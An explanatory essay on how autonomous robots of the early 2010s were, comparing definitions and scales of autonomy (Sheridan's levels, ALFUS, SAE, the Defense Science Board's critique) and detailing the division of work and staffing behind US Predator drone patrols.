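# How autonomous the robots of the early 2010s were, and why they relied on human operators

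## What robot autonomy means, and which robots were in use around 2012

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot performs a given function without human input while it runs. Robots in use around 2012 ranged from the bomb-disposal robots of police and soldiers, which a technician steered by joystick for the whole task, to robot vacuum cleaners that could clean a living room while the owner was out. The American company iRobot made well-known examples of both, the PackBot and the Roomba.

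Many other robots were in use in those years, including factory arms, armed drones, surgical robots, and vehicles on the sea floor and on Mars. Engineers, military planners and ethicists disagreed about how much these machines did by themselves. Some of the disagreement was about facts, and some came from vocabulary.

### The basic terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards, defines autonomy similarly to the definition above. Its *Robots and robotic devices* (2012) calls autonomy the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and the later edition, *Robotics* (2021), keeps that wording. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed the research literature and found that most papers that defined autonomy at all meant the absence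 of a human operator while the robot runs. Their example is a Roomba cleaning its assigned area.

The word "autonomy" also has another meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion. *State of the Art in Robotics* (National Research Council, 2005), an appendix to a study of how to prolong the life of the Hubble Space Telescope, uses it to mean the ability to make decisions as a person might. A factory arm has almost no autonomy in this sense, and the Council compares such arms to programmable looms and dishwashers. Yet the same arm has a fair amount of autonomy under ISO's definition, because nobody touches the controls while it works. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the robots of 2012 were autonomous because one is thinking of the machine's intelligence and the other of whether someone has to operate it. ISO's definition is the relevant one for judging how much robots depended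 on operators.

A robot's autonomy also depends on the function and the setting, so one machine can have a lot of it for one function and none for another. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, made this point in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), describing autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing. For example, a drone might hold its course between waypoints (map positions that its crew has entered) while the crew aims the camera. Partly for this reason, the Board disliked the idea of levels of autonomy, a scale that ranks how human and machine divide decisions and actions. More recently, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, recommends reporting separately what the robot can execute, how far the work proceeds without continuous input, and who approves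 high-risk actions, because a single label hides the differences.

An operator is a person who directs or supervises a robot while it is working, such as a surgeon controlling a surgical robot. ISO defines the term more loosely, as a person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot. It distinguishes the operator from the programmer, who prepares the task program, and from the recipient, who benefits from the service, such as a patient. An owner who starts a robot vacuum cleaner comes close to being an operator in ISO's sense, but is not one in the narrower sense if they then leave the house.

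Teleoperation is continuous remote control of a robot's movements by an operator. Astronauts used a joystick to move the robotic arms of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station this way, while watching the arm directly and through cameras. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) note in *Telerobotics* that the operator and robot are sometimes in the same room, and that the barrier between them may be danger or scale instead of distance. Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova (2013), in *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, quote the engineer Tom Sheridan's older phrase, "direct and continuous control", and explain that the robot responds to each command with a lag and that the operator has to understand a distant scene through whatever the sensors and communication link can deliver.

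In supervisory control, an operator sets goals or waypoints, the robot carries them out, and the operator watches and steps in when needed. For example, controllers on Earth told a Mars rover to go to a certain rock, and the rover used its own sensors and computers to find a safe path there. The National Research Council calls this arrangement "supervised autonomy". How well it works depends on neglect time, the length of time a robot can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, treats tolerance of neglect as a working measure of autonomy for mobile robots. A long neglect time leaves the operator free to attend to other robots, and the number of robots one operator can run at once is called the fan-out. In an intervention, a human takes over from, corrects or rescues a robot, such as by freeing a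 robot vacuum cleaner from a cable.

Various forms of shared control lie between teleoperation and supervisory control. In guarded motion, for example, the operator drives but onboard software blocks dangerous moves such as collisions. Idaho National Laboratory's patent *Robotic guarded motion system and method* describes one version. The robot's controller repeatedly calculates a distance *d* = *kv*, where *v* is the robot's current speed and *k* a constant, and measures the range to surrounding obstacles. If any obstacle is nearer than *d*, the controller lowers the speed, so the robot slows as it nears a wall even if the operator is pushing the joystick towards it. Because *d* grows with speed, a fast robot starts slowing farther from an obstacle, while a slow one can still get close to an object it needs to inspect.

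Lost-link behaviour is what a robot has been programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. The usual example is a drone that flies back to its base after its radio link drops. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* describes how an unmanned aircraft follows such a procedure until the link returns or the flight ends safely. It also notes that procedures differed between manufacturers and operators, which made the aircraft harder for air traffic controllers to predict. A drone flies without human input while its link is lost, but it follows a plan that someone chose before take-off.

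Three further terms describe the human's place in a decision. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop watches and can stop it, and a human out of the loop does neither. Suppose a robot arm has located a valve and planned how to turn it. If the arm stays still until the operator clicks "yes", the operator is in the loop. If it turns the valve while the operator watches, ready to press a stop button, the operator is on the loop. If it turns the valve with nobody supervising, the operator is out of the loop.

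Writers often use "human-in-the-loop" loosely. Murphy and Pratt (2012), in *Protection from Human Error*, apply it to systems in which the robot handles some of the control and a person keeps some role. Niemeyer and colleagues use it for telerobotics in general, which includes rovers that nobody steers. So when a machine is said to "keep a human in the loop", a person may approve every action or do much less.

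### Control, preparation and support

Arguments about autonomy often fail to distinguish three kinds of human work: control, preparation and support. Control is work done during the task, such as steering the robot, approving its actions and correcting it. Preparation is done beforehand and includes programming, mapping and fencing. Support goes on around the task and includes maintenance, planning and analysing any data the robot collects. The definition of autonomy given above covers only control, so a highly autonomous robot can still require a great deal of human labour.

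Factory arms can run by themselves because people have removed most of the surprises from their surroundings. According to the National Research Council, precisely made parts arrive on schedule at predetermined positions and orientations, so the arm has very little to adapt to once it is programmed. ISO's vocabulary covers the rest of this preparation, with entries for installation, commissioning (setting up and checking the system) and the safeguarded space around an industrial robot.

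Instructions prepared in advance can also leave more or less for the robot to decide. Kim and colleagues contrast a robot told to go "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" with one that is given only a destination and chooses its route as it goes. Neither needs an operator during the trip, but only the second can change its route if somebody leaves a box in the corridor.

Support is the easiest human role to overlook because it happens away from the robot. The Defense Science Board reported that the US military had rushed unmanned systems into theatre, that forces often first learned to use them in combat, and that the services needed extra staff to work around the systems' limitations. It also distinguished the person who controls a vehicle and its sensors from the team leader who plans the mission and the commander who assesses the wider situation. Better automatic navigation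 reduces the work of the person controlling the vehicle, but it may not help the team leader, the commander, or whoever has to watch the video.

Some cases don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Therapists who use humanoid robots with autistic children may program gestures and phrases between sessions and trigger them during a session. Goodrich and colleagues call the programming "offline teleoperation". A householder may carry a vacuum cleaner from room to room and let it clean each one alone, which Kim and colleagues class as control that passes back and forth between person and machine. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* describes controllers who program a Mars rover every day for a full day of autonomous work. That program is preparation if the task is one day's drive, but it is once-a-day control if the task is the whole mission. How much a robot did alone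 therefore depends on where the task begins and ends.

### The main robots in service

The table sets out the usual arrangement for each kind of machine. Individual models differed, and so did the phases of a single job.

| Robot | Typical work | What the human did during the task | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arms | Handling and assembling parts | Started, monitored and stopped the arm; did not guide its movements | Program written beforehand |
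| Warehouse robots | Carrying goods along set routes | Did not steer | Markers or commands from a guidance system |
| Vacuum cleaners | Cleaning household floors | Nothing while the robot cleaned a room; sometimes carried it to the next | Onboard software |
| Bomb-disposal robots | Inspecting and disrupting explosive devices | Drove the robot and worked its arm | Teleoperation |
| Armed drones | Surveillance and attack | Directed the aircraft and its sensors, handled communications, monitored its status | Teleoperation for some functions, supervisory control for others |
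| Surgical robots | Operating through small incisions | Moved the instruments from a console | Teleoperation |
| Underwater vehicles | Exploration, inspection, repair, salvage | Anything from continuous steering to occasional supervision | Varied by vehicle |
| Mars rovers | Driving to rocks and placing instruments on them | Chose targets, sent commands, dealt with the unexpected | Supervisory control |

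Part of this description relies on the National Research Council's account, which predates the period by some years. Niemeyer and colleagues describe much the same arrangements for bomb disposal, surgery and the Mars rovers a decade later, which suggests that the division of labour was fairly stable. The warehouse row is less certain because it is based on ISO's entry for the automated guided vehicle, a platform that follows a predetermined path, and ISO was mainly concerned with factories.

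A robot clearing a minefield and a rover on Mars both worked where it was too dangerous to send a person, but the rover needed more autonomy. The National Research Council observes that an operator could steer the minefield robot by remote control, whereas the delay in radio signals ruled this out for the rover.

### What to count

In five of the table's eight rows, a person directs the robot during its task at least some of the time. This does not show that most deployed robots relied on operators, because the table counts types of robot, not individual machines. The proportion also depends on how finely the types are divided. Splitting the underwater vehicles by how they were controlled, or adding a row for robot lawn mowers, would change it.

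Counting units gives each household vacuum cleaner the same weight as a Mars rover, so the apparent level of autonomy depends on sales and stock figures. Vacuum cleaners can outnumber all the bomb-disposal robots in the world, but that reveals little about how bomb disposal is done. Counting hazardous tasks instead gives more weight to work with explosives, combat and the deep sea, where operators were common. This method is also open to argument, since factory arms that weld or spray paint keep people away from harm too, and they work without anyone steering them.

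The definitions of "robot" and "reliance" can determine whether most robots relied on operators before any are counted. ISO requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy" and lists the "teleoperated device" among its examples of devices that are not robots. Read strictly, this excludes joystick-driven machines and makes the claim that most robots relied on continuous control false almost by definition. But the same document includes surgery and fire-fighting robots among professional service robots, which usually have a trained operator, so ISO does not seem to have applied the rule strictly. The Defense Science Board states that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. If any supervision counts as reliance, every robot relied on operators and the claim is trivially true.

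A more useful question is which functions, in which settings, needed continuous human input, and why. Murphy and Pratt suggest that a person may be kept involved because the technology cannot finish the task, because safety, liability or regulation requires it, or because a human is cheaper. Goodrich and colleagues add moral accountability and some expert operators' preference for direct control. The reason matters because better software would remove the need for an operator who was there to recognise objects for the robot, but not for one who was there because a hospital or an army wanted a responsible person at the controls.

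Whether a robot has an operator is thus weak evidence of what it can do alone. The Defense Science Board thought that the US military was underusing proven automatic functions, including take-off and landing, waypoint navigation and return to base. A factory arm can assemble parts all night without an operator but may fail at once if the parts arrive facing the wrong way.

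## Scales that rank autonomy, and the objections to them

The best-known scale of autonomy came out of work on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance, and how the job changes as a computer takes over more of it. They described ten levels of automation, which engineers later reworded and adapted for ships, aircraft and robots. In the wording that became standard, the levels are roughly these:

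1. The computer gives no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
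9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything, acts, and ignores the human.

Suppose an underwater robot arm has to take a nut off a bolt. At level 4, the software proposes a grip and the operator decides whether to use it. At level 5, the arm waits for the operator's approval. At level 6, it moves unless the operator objects in time, so the operator is now "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. The scale therefore ranks how much control the operator has, and a system at level 8 need not be more intelligent than one at level 4.

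A single list poorly describes a system that automates one part of a job heavily and another hardly at all. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem by splitting a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and giving each stage its own level. A robot that hunts for sea mines might sweep an area with sonar unaided, while software marks the echoes that look like mines. An officer then decides which echoes to inspect more closely, and the robot drives itself to those locations. Acquisition and action would score high, analysis in the middle, and the decision low. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the three researchers were more wary of automating decisions than information gathering, partly because people who no longer make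 a decision themselves may not notice when the computer gets it wrong.

### Scales made for robots and cars

Neither scheme accounts for how hard the job is. A robot that crosses an empty car park without help would get the same rating as one that does so in a collapsed building. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this in the 2000s with Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which has three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and human independence. An evaluator breaks a mission into subtasks, scores each one on all three axes, and combines the scores into a rating for the whole mission. Environmental difficulty might depend on the terrain and the number of obstacles, and human independence on how much of the time a person spends giving commands. The evaluator chooses the measures and their weights, so two ratings are comparable only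 if both evaluators made the same choices.

NIST also defined four simpler modes of operation, which the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes. In remote control, the operator watches the robot directly and commands it almost continuously. In teleoperation, the operator relies on feedback from sensors, and either controls the motors or keeps giving the robot small goals. A semi-autonomous robot runs by itself between exchanges with a person. A fully autonomous robot completes its mission "within a defined scope", adapting to conditions without human intervention.

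Kim and colleagues nevertheless classify ALFUS as a one-dimensional scale. This seems fair as far as autonomy goes, because mission complexity and environmental difficulty describe the job, and only human independence describes how much of it the robot does alone.

Beer, Fisk and Rogers wrote *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* as psychologists interested in service robots. They wanted designers to ask what a robot should do, as well as what it can do, because a badly chosen division of work can damage the user's trust or awareness of the situation. In the procedure given in their shorter 2014 article, the designer specifies the task, decides how much of the sensing, planning and acting the robot should do, and then assigns one of ten levels between manual work and full autonomy. For example, if the human and robot both sense the surroundings,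 the human plans, and the robot acts, the level is "batch processing". The designer then considers how that level is likely to affect workload, trust and acceptance.

Knowing who does the sensing, planning and acting does not always determine a robot's level of autonomy. Beer and her co-authors distinguish two kinds of shared control in which human and robot divide all three tasks in the same way. They differ in whether the human steps in unprompted or the robot asks for help.

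In 2014 SAE International, which sets standards for vehicles, published a six-level scale for cars, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed in some situations, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver can stop watching but has to take over when the car requests it. A level 4 car needs no driver in certain conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere a person could drive. Each number combines the answers to four questions: who steers, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system works.

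### Rating a drone sortie

The table shows how hard it is to give a whole machine one number. It rates a sortie by an armed Predator drone around 2011 on the ten-level scale.

| Function | Division of work | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | A pilot on the ground flew the aircraft by hand | 1 |
| Route following | The crew entered waypoints; the autopilot flew between them and displayed its progress | 7 |
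| Camera pointing | An operator searched by hand; software could then keep the camera on an object | 1 when searching, 7 when tracking |
| Target choice | People chose the target | 1 |
| Weapon release | The crew aimed, and the pilot fired | 1 |
| Landing | A pilot on the ground flew the aircraft by hand | 1 |

The Defense Science Board describes how waypoints were automatically converted into control movements, how sensors tracked targets, and how people matched aircraft to targets largely by hand. The row for weapon release reflects Predator crews' usual procedure. Some of the ratings are debatable. Route following could be a 6, for instance, since the crew could override the autopilot at any time.

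The six ratings average 3 if camera pointing counts as 7, and 2 if it counts as 1. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, and at level 2 it lists them all, but it did neither during the flight. Averaging ranks is dubious in any case. Weighting the functions by time would bring the figure close to 7, because the aircraft spent most of its hours following a route or circling. Rating the sortie by its most serious decision would give 1.

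When the aircraft lost its radio link, it flew a preset route home, and its crew could neither veto this nor receive a report of it. Taken literally, the scale rates this close to level 10, which is stranger still because flying a stored route was among the simplest things the aircraft did.

The other scales describe different features of the sortie. On the four-stage model, the tracking software automated part of acquiring information, but people still had to work out what the picture showed. ALFUS would also take into account the surroundings, which were fairly easy. The Board notes that most experience with unmanned systems had come in "benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority". The table would be different for another aircraft. The larger Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, took off and landed automatically, and the Board found that such functions were used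 inconsistently across platforms.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board published its objections to levels of autonomy in July 2012, having finished gathering evidence in October 2011. Its task force had reviewed many Department of Defense-funded studies of these levels and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

Part of its argument is that, as the sortie illustrates, a system can be at more than one level at once and that the division of work changes from one phase of a mission to the next.

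The Board was more worried about planners who treated the levels as a roadmap for development. To move a vehicle up a level, they concentrated on what the computer could do, when the Board thought they should have asked which combination of human and computer would do the job best. It blamed this approach for brittle designs, which work well in expected situations but fail in others, and for the extra people the services needed to make up for those failures. It also suspected that talk of levels increased commanders' fears of computers acting beyond anyone's control.

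Much of this criticism concerns misuse. According to the Board, Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing how human and machine interact at a given moment, and others misread them as steps of increasing difficulty. It is harder to judge whether the misreading led to brittle designs, because the Board relied on its observations of military programs and did not compare projects that used levels with projects that did not. The Board also described rushed deployments and a demand for patrols that outgrew the original plans, and either could explain much of the extra staff.

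The Board went further and claimed that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. It pointed to human supervision and to the limits that designers set on a machine's actions. A soldier out of radio contact similarly remains under orders. The Board's claim does not really conflict with NIST's definition, which requires only that the machine complete its mission within a defined scope and without intervention. A robot vacuum cleaner that works around a misplaced chair arguably meets NIST's standard but would not meet the Board's, because a person chose its task and limits.

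### The Board's alternative

Instead of levels, the Board proposed examining each design from three angles: whose work the automation helps with (the cognitive echelon view), when in the mission it operates (the timeline view), and what the whole system gives up in return (the trade space view).

The echelon view covers everyone from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. Most automation at the time helped the operator, while commanders' staff still assigned dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand. The Board thought planning software would be well suited to that task.

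The timeline view divides a mission into a beginning, a middle and an end. Developers had concentrated on the middle, particularly on following a planned route. The Board thought software could also draw up contingency plans before take-off, replan when circumstances changed, and sort the collected data and land the aircraft at the end.

In the trade space view, extra automation can upset five balances. A program that finds the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly with surprises. One that follows its plan efficiently may not check whether the plan still makes sense. The remaining balances are between central and distributed control, between short-term and long-term goals, and between close-up and wide views of the battlefield. For example, a drone's camera can supply so much close-up detail that people struggle to pick out what matters.

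When applied to the Predator sortie, the framework draws attention to take-off and landing, where existing technology could have replaced manual flying. But it produces no score, so it cannot rank two aircraft or help a regulator decide which rules apply to them. It was also unfinished. The Board called it a "candidate" and a starting point, and two of the trade-offs have their definitions swapped between the introductory list and the summary table.

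Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson extended the argument in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The beliefs they reject are:

- that autonomy has a single dimension;
- that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps;
- that autonomy is a component one can add to a machine;
- that "autonomous systems" are in fact autonomous;
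- that full autonomy would remove the need for humans and machines to collaborate;
- that a machine can simply substitute for a person;
- that full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

One objection to these scales is that autonomy has more than one dimension. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, while self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A rover might be able to cross a desert unaided while its operators still insist on approving every turn, which makes it more self-sufficient than self-directed and leaves some of its ability unused. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because the machine is free to do things it cannot do reliably.

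Their objection to substitution is that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A pilot whose aircraft follows its own route has less flying to do, but has to monitor the autopilot and recognise when to take over. The Board had drawn on Woods's earlier work, so the paper does not independently confirm the Board's view.

### What scales are still good for

Regulators use scales as well as designers. They often need categories, even crude ones, because a rule has to apply to some machines and not to others. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization, the global regulator of shipping, defined four degrees of ship autonomy. They depend on whether a ship has crew on board, whether people control it from elsewhere, and whether its operating system makes its own decisions. According to the National Academies, the organisation used these degrees to check how each of its existing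 rules might apply to such ships.

The shipping scales also avoid some of the mistakes that the Board criticised. The International Maritime Organization allows a ship to operate at more than one degree during a voyage. In a British industry code with six levels of control, the level may differ between functions on the same vessel. Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships, published five degrees in 2019 and specified for each one whether a human or the system acquires information, analyses it, makes decisions and initiates action. These are nearly the same four stages that Parasuraman and his co-authors had proposed. In the two highest degrees the system handles all four, and the difference is whether it always informs the human or does so only in an emergency, which the four stages do not cover.

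People can still interpret the same scale differently. The American Bureau of Shipping sorts Sheridan's ten levels into four groups and places levels 6 and 7 under "human in the loop". At level 7 the human finds out only after the computer has acted, so the label does not necessarily mean prior approval. The SAE scale is clearer on the point that matters most to a driver, because the driver must watch the road at level 2 but may stop at level 3.

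Researchers also need levels to compare ways of dividing work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which people did a simulated control task with the work divided between them and a computer in several ways. They performed best when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but only while everything worked normally. After the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. The experiment partly supports both sides, because the researchers needed defined levels to run it, but the effects depended on which part of the task the computer performed, and a single overall rating would have hidden that.

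### Newer scales

Recent authors have mostly adopted several dimensions but kept some kind of ranked scale. Kim and colleagues, who depart furthest from the older scales, propose six forms of autonomy, including the absence of an operator and the robot's own pursuit of goals. Separating these two helps describe drone swarms. A swarm and a teleoperated robot can both need a lot of human involvement, but the swarm also pursues goals by itself, while the teleoperated robot would sit idle without its operator. A scale on which more human involvement means less robot involvement cannot distinguish the two.

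*Toward Autonomous Clinics* combines the separate dimensions mentioned earlier with a single label. It rates the tasks or modules of clinical systems as low, assistant, task-based or high autonomy, and sets no fixed numerical cut-offs because acceptable error differs between, say, an ultrasound scan and an operation. A robot that stitched pigs' intestines by itself rates as task-based because a surgeon chose or confirmed the plan, supervised the stitching and could intervene. An ultrasound system that a specialist controlled remotely rates as low. The review still treats more human intervention as less autonomy, which is the assumption that Kim and colleagues reject.

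The same mixture appears in work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang use a single scale of five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still have a low level if its developer makes it wait for approval. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy alongside three other properties: how much an agent can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can handle. Under this scheme, a driverless taxi can score high for autonomy and low for range of tasks, because it needs no driver but can only drive.

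## Military drones: what the crews did and how many people they took

The Predator and the larger Reaper were American propeller-driven drones that could watch an area for many hours and fire missiles. The US Air Force flew them in combat air patrols, or orbits, each of which kept an aircraft over an area day and night. According to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, a patrol generally took four drones, three in the war zone and one at home for training.

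### One patrol, step by step

*Flying the RPA mission*, Clausen's article for the Air Force's news service, follows a patrol by a remotely piloted aircraft (RPA, the Air Force's preferred term) from take-off to landing. Clausen probably wrote it a few years after 2011, but the Defense Science Board's 2012 account describes the same division of work.

A launch crew at an airfield near the front started the aircraft, switched on its satellite terminal and flew the takeoff by hand, using a radio link that worked only within line of sight. The crew had to be nearby because satellite commands and video took a second or more to make the round trip to the United States, and a pilot who sees the runway a second late can't easily correct a bad landing.

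Once the aircraft had climbed, the launch crew handed control by satellite to a second crew in the United States, often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Technicians checked the new link. From then on the autopilot did most of the steering, while the pilot monitored the aircraft and changed the route when necessary. A sensor operator controlled the camera with help from tracking software, and a mission intelligence coordinator passed on information about threats and weather.

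The video also went to analysts at other sites. In Clausen's example, they had to tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. Computers carried and stored the video, but people had to decide what it showed.

If troops on the ground needed a strike, a controller travelling with them could radio the crew. The Defense Science Board reports that the regional air operations centre decided whether to attack high-value targets. Commanders preferred another aircraft to fire first, so that the drone could save its missiles.

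The aircraft could stay up much longer than a crew could work, so crews changed over mid-flight. A crew could also switch to an aircraft in a different war if the weather or the mission required it. At the end of the sortie, the American crew flew the drone back towards its base. The launch crew then took over again and landed it by hand. Another drone took its place over the target area.

The Air Force called this arrangement remote split operations. Its main attraction was that fewer people had to go to war. The Board puts the number deployed at a third of what flying the whole mission by line-of-sight radio would have required.

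### Who the 170 people were

The Board wrote that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support one patrol. It also reported that planners had expected 20 patrols but demand had grown to 85. At 170 people each, 20 patrols would take 3,400 people and 85 would take 14,450.

The second figure is only an illustration, because the Air Force never flew 85 patrols. In May 2008 it began its 24th Predator patrol, having doubled the number in a year, according to *Predator Combat Air Patrols Double in One Year* (2008). By the time of the Board's report it was flying 57, which at the same rate would take 9,690 people. It had orders to reach 65 by the end of fiscal 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Ramp Up* (2011). The calculation also assumes that staffing rises in proportion to the number of patrols, but patrols in a larger operation might share some maintenance and analysis.

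Most of the 170 people did not control the aircraft. Time took its breakdown from a staffing chart in the Board's report. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) is more detailed but gives no source, and its entries add up to 212.

| Work | Time, for a Predator patrol | The Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 76 | 77 |
| Processing and analysing intelligence | 52 | 42 (30 on video, 12 on signals) |
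| Flying the aircraft and operating its sensors | Under 15% of the total | 28 |
| Mission coordination | Not listed | 10 |
| Weapons and tactics | Not listed | 16 |
| Leadership | Not listed | 39 |

The two counts agree fairly well on maintenance and on the share of pilots and sensor operators, which is 13% in The Guardian's list. Without the leadership posts, The Guardian's total would be 173, so the two may differ mainly in whether they include commanders. Other Air Force figures vary too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Too Many People Needed for Unmanned*, General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, spoke of 140 people "per platform" and said the service could not sustain this indefinitely. A U.S. Air Force photograph caption gives nearly 200 per patrol. The 170 is a reasonable middle figure, but the number depends on who is counted.

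Operating day and night accounts for much of the total. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before counting leave or training. The Guardian lists ten pilots for the mission crew, though only one flies at a time. A reservist quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said that a drone needs more people per sortie than a crewed aircraft because it can stay in the air while fresh crews take over.

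The Air Force often had too few of those crews. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School surveyed Predator crews in December 2006 and found "a pervasive problem with chronic fatigue", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews were still in what one officer called "surge mode" as the service approached 65 patrols. In 2015 the Secretary of Defense approved a cut to 60 patrols to relieve the crews. The magazine reported at the time that the Air Force was producing 180 drone pilots a year and needed 300.

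Better automatic flying would have helped these crews but would not have shrunk the whole operation much. If one pilot and one sensor operator could have run two aircraft at once, the operation would have needed about 14 fewer people out of 212, based on The Guardian's figures.

The Global Hawk flew itself well, taking off and landing automatically, but it needed more people than the Predator. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, an Air Force spokesman put the figure at around 260 per patrol, including some 160 imagery analysts. Time gives 96 people for the same work, so the counts differ here as well. The spokesman warned against a direct comparison with the Predator because the Global Hawk collected far more information. That is also why it needed so many people, since someone had to examine everything it collected.

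Air Force Secretary Michael Donley said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act* that the service had stopped at 65 patrols partly because of budgets and partly because sensors were gathering more data than analysts could use. The Board reports that the Predator's growing output had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of what it collected reached soldiers on foot. The Board expected new cameras that filmed a wide area at once to need as many as 2,000 analysts per orbit unless software took over some of the work.

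### Why proven automation went unused

The Board's explanation for why automatic landing and other proven functions were not in wider use begins with the way the drones entered service.

The first Predators were remotely operated prototypes, built to show that such an aircraft was useful. Their designers gave little thought to which tasks a computer might take over. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan then wanted as many as they could get, and no unmanned system finished formal operational testing before the services deployed it.

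The software was hard to change because contractors owned much of it, and the government had to go back to the original developer for each improvement. The Board recommended that the services buy the software separately from the aircraft and own the code, so that any company or laboratory could upgrade it.

The Board also found that operators and commanders did not trust automatic functions to work as intended in every situation. Some of this distrust was probably sensible, because the systems had gone through so little testing. Poor control stations made it worse, and the Board describes ones that relied on separate displays and laborious manual procedures. A careful operator who could not tell whether the machine was still following the mission's priorities had good reason to keep flying by hand, and the Board wanted interfaces that would show this.

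Small drones carried by soldiers had similar problems. Often one person flew the drone while another watched raw video. The Board thought existing software could let a single part-time operator handle several drones, by planning their flight paths and alerting the operator when something of interest appeared. It does not report a trial in which one soldier did this in combat.

The Board made a bolder claim about the Predator, that automating take-off and landing could cut operating costs by 30%. It doesn't explain how it reached that figure, which is hard to reconcile with The Guardian's staffing list, where only 8 people are launch pilots or sensor operators. Shorter training and fewer crashes might explain some of the difference.

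Staffing records show how many people the services assigned to drones and how those people worked. Because wartime haste, old software and habit also affected staffing and working practices, the records can't establish how much a drone of 2011 could have done alone. The Global Hawk shows that automatic landing was possible, but no comparable evidence shows that software could have replaced the analysts. The Board listed perception among the fields that still needed research.

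### The Army and the Air Force

The Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, took off and landed automatically. Its operators were usually enlisted soldiers trained for the job. The Air Force mostly used officers who were already qualified pilots. *Attrition* (2008), from the military news website StrategyPage, says that many of these pilots served only three years on drones before going back to crewed aircraft. It adds that the Army had enough operators, but the Air Force was short of them and had begun to train officers who were not pilots.

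Training differed just as much. The Board reports that the Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member and the Army three months for the same position. Automatic landing may explain part of the difference, since an Army operator did not have to learn to land by hand, but the services also used their drones differently. The Army wanted operators near the troops they supported to control the drones, while Air Force crews flew from another continent and had to know up to three sets of rules of engagement. The Board wanted the two approaches reconciled but did not work out how much of the training gap came from automation.

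Culture may have affected the technology as well as the training. A service that already has trained pilots has less reason to pay for software that lands the aircraft, and its pilots may not want it. This is an inference, but *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) lends it some support. Norton, an Air Force officer writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, found that each service had developed its own staffing methods because nobody had coordinated them. He discusses the choice between officers and enlisted operators partly as a matter of service culture, and he built a model of mission requirements to make that choice less emotional.

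Norton concluded that the services' missions justified some of their differences, so he did not think they should all copy the Army. He looked for savings in who did the work, which would not change how autonomous the aircraft were. An enlisted operator always costs less than an officer. He estimated that using some civilians for Air Force launches and landings would save about $25.65 million over the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, and that using them to fly drones to and from their patrol areas would save another $68.3 million.

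### Accidents and lost links

The Board says that the accident rate for most unmanned systems had come to match that of crewed aircraft because of better technology, experience and revised procedures. It adds that automatic take-off and landing had made flying safer for the organisations that used them. It gives no accident counts for either claim.

Craig Whitlock of The Washington Post reviewed military accident reports for *When Drones Fall from the Sky*, published in June 2014, and found that more than 400 large US military drones had been in major accidents since 2001. This doesn't contradict the Board, because drone flying had increased enormously and a total doesn't measure the accident rate per hour. Neither source shows that the Army's landing method prevented crashes. Showing that would require data on landing accidents per landing for similar aircraft in similar conditions.

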